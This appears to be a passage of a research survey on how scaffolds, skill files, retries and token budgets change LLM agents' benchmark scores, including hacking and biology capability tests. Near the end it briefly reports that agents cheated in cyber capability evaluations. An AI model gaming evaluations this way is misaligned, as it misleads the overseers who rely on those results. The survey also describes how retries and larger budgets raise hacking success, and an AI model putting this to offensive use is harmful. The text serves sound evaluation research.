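METR found hardly any difference between scaffolds, while Starace and Gundlach and colleagues found large ones. The strength of the baseline scaffold explains part of the disagreement. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a set of software bugs in the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% in HAL's generalist scaffold. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was almost 48 points. A specialist scaffold shows a large gain when the baseline halves the model's score. METR, by contrast, compared Claude Code and Codex with scaffolds it already used for its own measurements.

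The name "ReAct" is a poor guide to a scaffold's quality. In 2024, METR tested another group's version of ReAct and a popular agent called AutoGPT. Both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic loop with the same model, even after METR fixed how the ReAct version handled long outputs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested four scaffolds on simulated customer service, and ReAct came last for all three models. GPT-4o scored 26.7 points higher with its built-in tool calling than with ReAct. But there were only 15 tasks, so the gap was four tasks, and repeating a run could change a score by two tasks.

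Other differences come from how well a scaffold suits the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Such a low score would be weak evidence about the scaffold's design. Gundlach and colleagues warn of the opposite problem with specialist scaffolds, whose developers may have tuned them to a particular benchmark. In that case, the gains might not carry over to similar work elsewhere.

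Random variation between runs can also be mistaken for an effect of the scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool runs commands. On difficult software bugs, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did switching scaffolds. Switching models changed 26%. With only 45 tasks, the study had about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points between two scaffolds. Small comparisons therefore can't show that two scaffolds are equally good, and a large gap in one run may disappear in the next.

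*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a larger test, reached the opposite conclusion from Gundlach and colleagues about models and scaffolds. It ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. Two of the models solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for scaffolds to matter. The third, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6% across scaffolds. The three models are all strong and vary much less than the 18 on HAL.

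The choice of outcome also matters, as it did in Vats and Golev's comparison. Kimi K3's scores on that benchmark were within 2 points of each other across all three scaffolds, but it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another. Such a difference in token use can affect a safety test if the attack requires thousands of attempts, or if the tester's budget is too small for the less efficient scaffold to finish.

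The scaffold that sends the least text at each step can still use the most tokens overall. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Code sent 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sent 800. But with one DeepSeek model, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code took 104. Because each step resends the earlier history, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

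### The fit between a model and its scaffold

An average across models can hide large effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold. On 445 software tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Qwen3.8 27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is the limit on the length of a single response. When the model reached this limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. Reaching the limit ended 34 attempts in OpenCode, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, the model passed 99 of 146 attempts at the affected tasks, up from 86, but this increase was not statistically significant.

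The same scaffold, OpenCode, was the best of the three for another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the 45 hardest tasks, that model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs. The best scaffold for a model can also depend on the work. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, and OpenCode was the best of them for Qwen3.8 27B. The model scored 65.1 out of 100 in OpenCode and 25.9 in another scaffold, Goose.

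These interactions can change which model appears better. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both moved from the generalist scaffold to the specialist one, compared with 50% if the orders were unrelated. On another benchmark, the rankings in two scaffolds were negatively correlated.

A developer can also train a model to fit its scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, which outside developers could not easily copy. They found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, but could not establish why. If this kind of training is responsible, the advantage comes partly from the weights, and copying only the scaffold would not reproduce all of it.

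Other results suggest that the advantage is usually small. In METR's test, Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a larger gap from a public leaderboard for another software benchmark, which lists Opus 4.5 at 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That comparison does not show how much scores vary between runs.

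### Whether stronger models depend less on scaffolds

Some evidence suggests that stronger models work well in a wider range of scaffolds. If so, developers could worry less about having tested with the wrong one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that published SWE-bench scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The spread in log-odds also fell, from 0.83 to 0.24, so the higher scores alone don't explain the smaller range. But the Opus figures combine two models and cover only three scaffolds, so they had less opportunity to vary.

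Yao, Tan and colleagues offer a better comparison, because they ran the same seven scaffolds with ten models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8 27B. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds. The rank correlation was −0.76, and still −0.67 without Qwen3.8 27B.

Those scores gave credit for partly finished tasks. The choice of scaffold mattered more when only fully completed tasks counted. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied little between scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9.1 points. Choosing a scaffold for each model based on one set of tasks, rather than using the best single scaffold for all models, raised the share of other tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points but barely changed the average score. Each combination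 of model and scaffold was run only once per task, so chance may account for some of the variation.

Many dangerous tasks resemble the all-or-nothing measure, since a partly completed attack may do no harm. A strong model's stable average score is therefore weak evidence that a better scaffold would not help it complete an attack. To measure a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. With few tasks, the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, but rerunning the best-scoring scaffold would correct for this.

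### What a search scaffold can do that its model cannot

These experiments don't explain why a simple loop helps a model that can already reason well. Gai, Adam Block and Andrej Risteski offer a mathematical explanation in their October 2026 paper on computational separations. Its central example is finding a route between places joined by one-way roads.

Suppose each call to the model answers only whether there is a road from one place to another, which is an easy lookup. The scaffold keeps a list of the places it has reached. It uses these calls to find the roads out of each one, adds any new places to the list, and continues until it reaches the destination or runs out of places to explore. For a network of 1,000 places, this takes at most a million calls and always gives the right answer.

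Now suppose a model has to read the whole map and say whether a route exists. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of processing stages before it writes each token. The route may need far more steps than that. Gai and co-authors prove that no model of this kind can solve the problem for maps of every size, even if it first writes a short chain of thought, meaning one whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Doubling the map allows such a chain only a few more tokens. There are so few possible chains of this length that a fixed number of processing stages could check all of them in parallel, so writing one adds no fundamental power.

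The proof assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of components. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, models with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it can guess the right step each time. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in NL, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NL.

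The result depends on the chain of thought being short. Current reasoning models can write many thousands of tokens, and a long enough chain can carry out the search itself. Gai et al. tested this with small models on 20-step arithmetic problems. A model that had learned to write only a few of the steps did much worse alone than in a scaffold that checked each step and let it try again. Once it had learned to write 19 or 20 steps, it did as well without the scaffold.

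One experiment tested whether a model could learn to do without its scaffold on competition mathematics. The scaffold had Qwen3 1.7B write several solutions and then combine them in stages. With 85 calls per problem, the model reached 43.6% accuracy. When the same model was fine-tuned on records of this process to imitate it in one response, it reached only about 36%. Changing more of its weights during fine-tuning made little difference, but a model with 4 billion parameters, trained in the same way, matched the smaller model's accuracy with the scaffold.

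The scaffold was less useful for QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write mathematical proofs. None of the versions with up to seven calls clearly improved its results, though one with 40 calls did.

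## Skill files and expert instructions

A skill file gives a model a procedure for one kind of task, such as reading financial filings or estimating flood risk, whereas a scaffold usually organises the model's work the same way for every task. Skill files resemble the written procedures that McGinness and Baumgartner put in their prompts, except that the model opens a skill file only when a task needs it. Public collections of these files have grown quickly. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million, including some duplicates. Of the packages they could download, 60% contained only an instruction document, and the median instruction document was about 1,200 tokens long.

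### How an agent finds and follows a skill file

A skill file is really a folder. Its one required document, `SKILL.md`, has a header with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. Any scripts or other material sit alongside it. Here is an invented example for adding up rainfall records:

```
name: rainfall-totals
description: Use when a task asks for monthly or yearly
  rainfall totals from weather-station spreadsheets.

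1. Check the station's notes for the unit. If it is inches,
   multiply by 25.4 to get millimetres.
2. Count "T" (a trace of rain) as 0. Count a blank cell as
   missing, not as 0.
3. If a month has more than three missing days, mark its
   total as incomplete.
4. Run scripts/totals.py on the cleaned file.
5. Check that the monthly totals add up to the yearly total.
```

A capable model could add up the columns without help, but it might still treat blank cells as dry days or submit the result without checking it.

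Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, describe how Claude Code, Codex and similar scaffolds handle these files:

1. When a session starts, the scaffold scans its skill folders and puts each skill's name and description in the model's context.
2. The model compares the descriptions with the task and asks for any skill that looks relevant.
3. The scaffold adds that skill's instructions to the context.
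4. The model follows the instructions, opening scripts and reference documents as it needs them.

This stops a large library from filling the context. But the model has only the description in step 2, so it may never open a good procedure if the description is vague.

### Gains from expert-written skill files

SkillsBench measures how much skill files help when an expert has chosen them for the task. Li and colleagues selected the tasks from 400 submitted by 142 contributors. Most of the 87 they chose would take a specialist one to four hours. The researchers tested 18 pairings of a model with a scaffold, and each pairing attempted every task three times with skill files and three times without. The task instructions never mentioned the skill files, and fixed test scripts graded each attempt as a pass or fail. The researchers also screened the skill files for answers and required each file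 to apply to a whole class of problems.

The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained the least, 4.1 percentage points, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 gained the most, 25.7 points. The gains also varied by domain:

| Domain | Gain (pp) | Without skill files | With skill files | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
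| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skill files help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data, and least where models already have good methods. But each domain has so few tasks that one or two can change how the domains rank.

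Ten of the 87 tasks account for nearly half of the total gain from skill files. Skill files added an average of 67 points on those ten tasks and about 10 points on the other 77.

One of those ten tasks is to identify which river stations in the United States are at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, agents improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and only 1.9% of attempts passed. With a skill file that specified the US Geological Survey's standard method and the function calls needed to apply it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

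Some of the ten skill files also described the exact file format or a numerical property that the test scripts checked. Professionals need to know such conventions too, but the gain from describing them may be smaller on work with looser requirements.

A skill file might change how a model behaves simply by adding text to the context. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) tested this on logic and mathematics problems by altering parts of skill files. Renaming a skill or rewording its procedure mostly preserved its effect, but putting a different procedure under the same name removed the largest gains, so the procedure seems to matter most.

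### Model strength and file length

With skill files, some weaker models matched stronger models that had none. Li and colleagues' example is MiniMax M2.7, which scored 34.9% with skill files, compared with 32.7% for GLM 5.1 without them, though a 2-point gap is within the noise. A clearer case in their results is GLM 5.1, which scored 58.4% with skill files, compared with 51.5% for GPT-5.5 without them in the same scaffold. A tester who ran only GPT-5.5 without skill files would underestimate what people could already do with the weaker model. When both models had skill files, GPT-5.5 kept its lead, scoring 67.3%.

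The weakest models do not necessarily gain the most from skill files, because a model has to find and follow the instructions to benefit. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite opened a task's skill files in only 46% of its attempts, compared with 99% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) put the skill text directly into the prompt, and weaker models then benefited more consistently than frontier ones.

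Gains were smaller when skill files were longer or more numerous. Skill files added about 20 points on the half of SkillsBench tasks with the shortest instructions, but 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1.

These comparisons are between different tasks, so length may not be the cause. A task that needs several long manuals may be harder to help with. The experimental settings may also have penalised long files. Li and colleagues list a context limit of 8,000 tokens, beyond which the scaffold dropped the oldest turns. If this limit applied throughout, a long skill file would have taken up much of the context, and the scaffold might have dropped it before the agent finished.

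### Skill files that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write skill files in place of the experts. One agent inspected the task and its environment and wrote a skill file, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only that file to help it.

| Configuration | No skill files | Self-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
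| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The skill files that models wrote for themselves lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points. This suggests that expert files help because they contain something the model would not have produced on its own, and that a written plan alone is not enough. A model that doesn't use the standard flood-risk method when solving the task probably won't include it when writing instructions either.

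That explains why self-written files might add nothing, but not why they would make results worse. Li and colleagues read some of the attempts to find out why. In one case, the skill file wrongly listed the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand, but the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept that reading of the data. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run, writing the skill file sometimes left the second agent no chance to finish the task.

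In Codex and Gemini CLI, agents never opened or mentioned the self-written file in 10 of the 12 attempts the researchers examined. The contents of a file can't affect an agent that never opens it, so something else in the set-up may have lowered those scores. Missing attempts could account for at most about 3 points of the drop. The experiment shows that this way of producing skill files failed, but it is weak evidence that models can't write useful ones.

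Model-written files worked better in other studies. In the single-prompt tests in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, they often did better than handcrafted ones. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned records of agents' earlier attempts into skill files, using two agents and three benchmarks. Files made from five successful attempts raised success rates by 11 to 29 points, while files made from five failed attempts lowered them by 2 to 11 points.

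The successful attempts showed which approach had passed the test, information that the agents in SkillsBench did not have. Jiang and colleagues also matched the test tasks to the ones that had produced the attempts, so a file could carry over much of a working solution, which SkillsBench's rules forbid.

Jiang and colleagues then classified how the files had affected a sample of attempts. In 65.7% of the cases with skill files, the main effect was to keep the agent to a reliable sequence of steps, and in only 4.5% it was to supply missing facts. The flood-risk file seems to have worked differently, but an expert wrote it, whereas a file made from an agent's own attempts can't contain much that the agent had not already found out.

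### Smaller gains from public skill files

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Skills-Bench* that public skill files gave almost no average benefit for software work. They chose 98 files, paired each with a real software project, and had a language model write ten tasks based on each file's contents. Four configurations attempted every task once with the file and once without, which gave 3,920 pairs of results. Each result's score was the share of automatic tests it passed.

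That share rose from 76.6% to 76.9% on average. In 69% of pairs, the result was the same with and without the file. Of the 98 files, four helped and two hurt by a statistically significant amount. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone could produce about five such results, so some of the six may be flukes.

The two largest effects are more convincing because they went in the same direction in all four configurations. A file explaining how to use Viper, a library for managing a program's settings, raised the share of passed checks from 59.6% to 77.3%. Agents used Viper in all 40 attempts with the file. Without the file, they didn't use it in half of their attempts and often wrote faulty replacements. The other file, which covered asyncio, a Python library for running several operations at once, lowered the share from 83.2% to 66.2%.

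A skill file can help only if the agent would otherwise leave something out. On tasks that used the testing tool Vitest, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the necessary software 4 times out of 10 without the skill file and every time with it, and its average score rose by 41 points. The other three configurations already installed the software almost every time, and they did not benefit consistently.

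Han and colleagues conclude that the value of a skill file depends on the configuration. When they moved the same model between Codex and Claude Code, 40 of the 98 files switched between helping and hurting. But they ran each task only once in each condition, so a file with no real effect could easily have switched by chance.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested public skill files on SkillsBench's tasks. It first repeated the original comparison with three models in each of three scaffolds. The benchmark's skill files raised scores in all nine configurations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, averaging 12.8 points.

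Skill files raised GPT-5.5's score in Codex by 19.7 points in Li and colleagues' original study and by 11.9 in the repeat, even though Cheng and colleagues explicitly told agents to use the files. Different settings may explain the gap. Cheng and colleagues also counted every time-out as a failure, while Li and colleagues counted a timed-out attempt only if they had no completed attempt to use instead. Li and colleagues' method could hide the harm from a skill file that slows an agent down.

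For the 23 tasks that came with a single skill, Cheng and colleagues then searched for substitutes among 37,596 public skills. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the candidates by relevance, and agents tried the top five one at a time.

| Configuration | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Top-ranked public skill | Average of top five public skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
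| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

Across the three configurations, the benchmark's skills added an average of 10.1 points, and the top-ranked public skills added 4.8. Each configuration made only 69 attempts per condition, so the difference between the two sets of skills is just three to five attempts per configuration.

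### Retrieval, curation and task selection

Failure to retrieve the skill files cannot explain why Han and colleagues found so little benefit, because they loaded the relevant file into the agent's context at the start of each attempt. Their choice of models doesn't seem to explain it either, since two of the models they tested, GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.6, gained 11.5 and 20.6 points on SkillsBench. The agents also had room to improve, since they failed 23% of the checks without skill files.

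The focus on software is part of the explanation. Even on SkillsBench, software tasks gained 11.6 points, 5 fewer than the average. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) proposes that skill files matter less when the environment gives an agent informative feedback. That would fit software, where an agent can run its code and read the error messages.

Curation probably explains more. Li and colleagues rated public skills on a 12-point quality scale and chose their benchmark's skills from the top quarter. These averaged 10.1 points, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Cheng and colleagues kept the tasks the same and found that the top-ranked public skills gave about half the benefit.

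That comparison reflects both a skill's quality and its fit to the task. For a task that involved cleaning laboratory data, the top-ranked public skill could convert medical units, but only if the agent already knew which units the values were in, which it had to work out as part of the task. Cheng and colleagues therefore broke each task into separate operations and re-ranked the public skills by how well they supported those operations. Agents scored 4 to 6 points higher with the new top-ranked skills than with the old ones, which made the new choices about as useful as the benchmark's own skills. But the gain amounts to only three or four more successes per configuration, and it was measured on the same tasks that had led them to the method.

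Task selection may explain much of the remaining difference, because SkillsBench's reviewers screened out tasks on which skill files had no effect. If they had kept one such task for every task they accepted, the average gain would have been about 8 points. Cheng and colleagues used the same tasks, so their results have the same bias. Han and colleagues wrote tasks to suit each skill file but did not select them by whether agents needed the help.

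None of these studies compared expert-written and public files on the same unscreened tasks, so they can't separate the effects of curation and task selection. SkillsBench's average probably overstates the benefit for someone who installs a popular skill for everyday work. It is more relevant to someone who has an expert write instructions for a task the agent keeps failing.

### Finding the right skill in a large library

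SkillsBench gave agents only the one to seven skills that came with each task, but on average the agents opened at least one skill in about 73% of attempts. In ordinary use, an agent may have to choose from a library of mostly irrelevant skills.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) had agents search a collection of 34,000 real skills. The gains from skills shrank steadily as conditions became more realistic. In the hardest conditions, which included no hand-picked skills, pass rates were close to those without any skills. Rewriting the retrieved skills for the task recovered much of the loss if they were already reasonably relevant and well written.

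Jiang and colleagues varied the size of the skill library while keeping the intended skill in it. With 5 skills in the library, 29.6% of the skills that agents used were the intended one, compared with 20% expected from random choice. With 100 skills, the share fell to 3.3%, compared with 1% from random choice. Yet the agents' success rates on the tasks stayed stable, partly because related skills sometimes helped and the intended skill didn't always. How often an agent picks the intended skill is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do the task.

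### Skill files that lead agents astray

An agent can open a relevant skill file and still misapply it. In one of Han and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to write four workflow files in a folder called `ci/`. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks without the skill file. The skill file contained a suitable template, but the template's first line gave a different folder. The agent copied that location too, and failed 14 checks because the test script couldn't find the files.

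In 118 pairs of attempts, the share of passed checks was at least 50 percentage points lower with the skill file than without it. In 39 of those pairs, the tests flagged the agent's output as missing or in the wrong place only in the attempt with the skill file. Han and colleagues recommend avoiding templates with fixed paths and values in skill files.

Other skill files prescribe a method that is sound but too demanding for the agent. One SkillsBench task is to schedule exams, and its skills favour integer programming, an exact but often slow way of finding the best schedule. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash in Codex passed all three attempts without the skills, including one in which it used a simpler search. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three. GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts with the same skills, although in one its integer-programming run also stopped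 early and it switched to a simpler method.

Harm on this scale was rare across SkillsBench. Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, but the largest drop was only 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 attempts.

When a task comes with several skills, the agent also has to reconcile their advice and pass results from one to the next. On the 41 SkillsBench tasks with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues kept the skills the same but added a plan that specified when to use each one and what it should produce for the next. This raised pass rates by 6.5 to 11.4 points. On a task that involved copying dates and totals from receipts into a spreadsheet, GPT-5.5 went from failing all three attempts to passing all three. Following the plan, the model first saved the text of each receipt, and in one attempt it used that text to correct the totals before rebuilding the spreadsheet. The researchers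 wrote the plans by hand after reading each task, so part of the gain came from human planning.

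## Gains on cyber and biology tests

Most of the gains measured so far come from tests of mathematics, software or office work. Claims that a model cannot do something dangerous rely on other tests, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or designing biological material. An add-on that raises a software benchmark score by ten points may not raise scores on these tests by the same amount.

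Gains on dangerous tasks could be larger, since developers have probably put less effort into them and the specialist procedures they require are scarce in training data. They could also be smaller, because a scaffold can't supply knowledge that isn't in the weights, the prompt or a searchable source. It also can't supply the manual skill that much laboratory work requires.

### Scaffolds and retries on hacking tasks

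The usual hacking test is a capture-the-flag task, in which an agent must exploit a planted weakness to find a hidden string of text called the flag. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested how much simple improvements could raise GPT-4o's performance on 85 such tasks from a practice site for high-school students.

| GPT-4o agent | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
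|---|---|---|
| Basic scaffold | 1 | 26 |
| Basic scaffold | 10 | 43 |
| ReAct with more tools and turns | 5 | 78 |
| ReAct with more tools and turns, plus a planning step | 5 | 79 |

The best agent solved 36 more tasks than the basic scaffold did with twice as many attempts, so retries explain only part of the gain. Longer attempts also explain little of it. The best agent had 30 turns per attempt and the basic scaffold had 10, but a version of the best agent with only 10 turns still solved 77 tasks. However, that version used a second model, o1-preview, for planning.

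Much of the improvement probably came from removing basic obstacles. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five actions and at most 500 characters of each result, a handicap similar to one OpenAI found on ARC-AGI-3. Turtayev and colleagues also tested the version with the o1-preview planner, which solved 81 tasks, by removing one feature at a time. It solved three fewer tasks without the planning step, three fewer without the extra software, and eight fewer without a feature that made GPT-4o write its commands in a fixed format.

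Some answers may have been in the models' training data, since agents occasionally submitted a flag that belonged to a different task. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven looked easy enough to solve in a turn or two.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) explains why hacking suits repeated attempts. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, so doesn't need an unreliable verifier, and the possible profits can pay for a lot of computation. The researchers tested an open model with 32 billion parameters on 36 tasks from the same benchmark. Their most effective method was to have the model read the record of each failed attempt and revise its prompt before trying again. With eight GPU-hours of computation, which cost less than $36, the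 success rate rose from 58% on a single attempt to over 81% when a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

This method works only if the attacker can reset the task. A program on the attacker's own computer allows unlimited attempts, but a live network may lock an account or block an address after a few failures. Gains from retries on capture-the-flag tasks therefore probably overstate the gains against a live network. An attacker could still improve the agent on practice tasks first, but Wei and colleagues found that this took much more computation.

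AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two scaffolds running the same leading model, each with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI staff spent two weeks improving their agent's prompts, tools and structure, which raised its success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as the old one to reach a 25% success rate. The gain in success rate was much smaller than GPT-4o's, probably in part because AISI started from its previous best scaffold instead of a basic one. AISI does not make clear whether staff measured the gain on the same tasks they had used for tuning. If they did, the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

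Two weeks of work by one team may also miss methods that outsiders would find. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two public hacking competitions. Both work at Palisade Research, which had also run the GPT-4o study. They chose the first competition's 20 tasks so that AI would solve about half, based on preliminary tests of Palisade's 2024 agent. Four of the seven agents solved 19. One of the four had taken about 500 hours to develop and another 17 hours, while a third was simply Claude Code with a prompt about this type of competition. Palisade's 2024 agent solved 14, so the tasks were also easier than expected.

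In the second competition, the agent that had taken 500 hours to build solved 20 of the 62 tasks, while Palisade's three agents solved between two and five. About two-thirds of the tasks required connecting to another machine, which Palisade's scaffold was not designed to do. The teams chose their own models, so neither competition isolates the effect of the scaffold. But someone who saw only the Palisade agents' scores in the second competition could easily have mistaken a limit of the scaffold for a limit of the models.

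### Larger budgets on cyber tasks

The best evidence on token budgets also comes from hacking tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the institute and the security company Irregular ran models with far larger budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, so each further point required more tokens than the last. Even so, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, but a tester has to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks.

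AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) expresses the gain as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Tasks that take a skilled human longer also tend to take an agent more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

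Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI found that, among models released over the preceding year, the upward trend in the time horizon was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

McFadyen and colleagues examined AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens, so the results don't show the models' limits. AISI told the agents whether they had found the right flag.

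A larger token budget helps only if the model has the necessary skills. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report results for five models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at the largest budgets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving, apparently because the later steps were beyond its ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, had also stopped improving, but only after completing most of the steps.

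In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Five months earlier, AISI had said that models struggled with attacks that required success at several stages. Better models must account for much of that change, because Sonnet 4.5 could not get nearly as far with the same budget.

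Some of the measured success may come from cheating rather than hacking skill. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Longer attempts give an agent more opportunities to cheat, so cheating could account for some of the gain from larger budgets.

### Biology tests with tools

Paired measurements are harder to find for biology. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It asked 15 models to propose mutations in 30 hazardous scenarios and scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything dangerous. The models first made proposals without tools, then revised them over up to four rounds with help from specialised biology software.

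The score is roughly how many standard deviations riskier a model's proposals are than the average measured mutation. It rose from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 with tools and revision. The share of proposals in the riskiest tenth of measured mutations rose only from 21.4% to 23.5%, while random choice would give 10%. The models therefore had most of the measured ability without tools, and tools and revision raised the riskiness of the typical proposal more than they raised the number of extreme ones.

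Revision alone might have produced some of this gain. Wang and colleagues tested this by having models revise their proposals without tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the effect of revision from that of the tools. They also ran the models at low reasoning effort where they could, so the gain might differ at higher effort.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that combined biology with programming. The agents had tools in every run, so the results can't show how much the tools helped, but they do suggest that web search falls short when there is no published method to find. The best models scored 100% on the two tasks with well-documented methods. On the third task, which had no published method, the best score was 78%, even though the agents could search the web.

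That comparison is incomplete because three models refused every attempt at the third task and a fourth refused over 90%. The three included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which might have scored higher than 78%. Refusals generally make it hard to show that a model can't do a task, since a model that refuses may still be able to do it.

One of the documented tasks was to write a program for a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues also tried this with a real robot, using OpenAI's o4-mini. A person ran each program and gave the model any error messages until the program worked, and all three experiments succeeded. The model had done less well in simulation, probably because it did not always check its work with the simulator it had been given. A scaffold that required this check might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also weaken the argument from manual skill, because a robot can do some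 of the physical work, though a person still had to help.

AISI's results on plasmid design show a different limit. A plasmid is a small circular piece of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, agents with web search and biology software could find the DNA sequences they needed from only a general description of the goal, but they struggled to complete a whole design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. AISI gave its agents tools throughout, so these results don't measure how much tools add. They may also be out of date, since the agents in *ABC-Bench* did well on a related design task a few months later.

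AISI also found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people with only the internet. This is evidence of how much a model helps a person, and a better scaffold could increase the benefit or leave it unchanged.

### How well general benchmarks predict these gains

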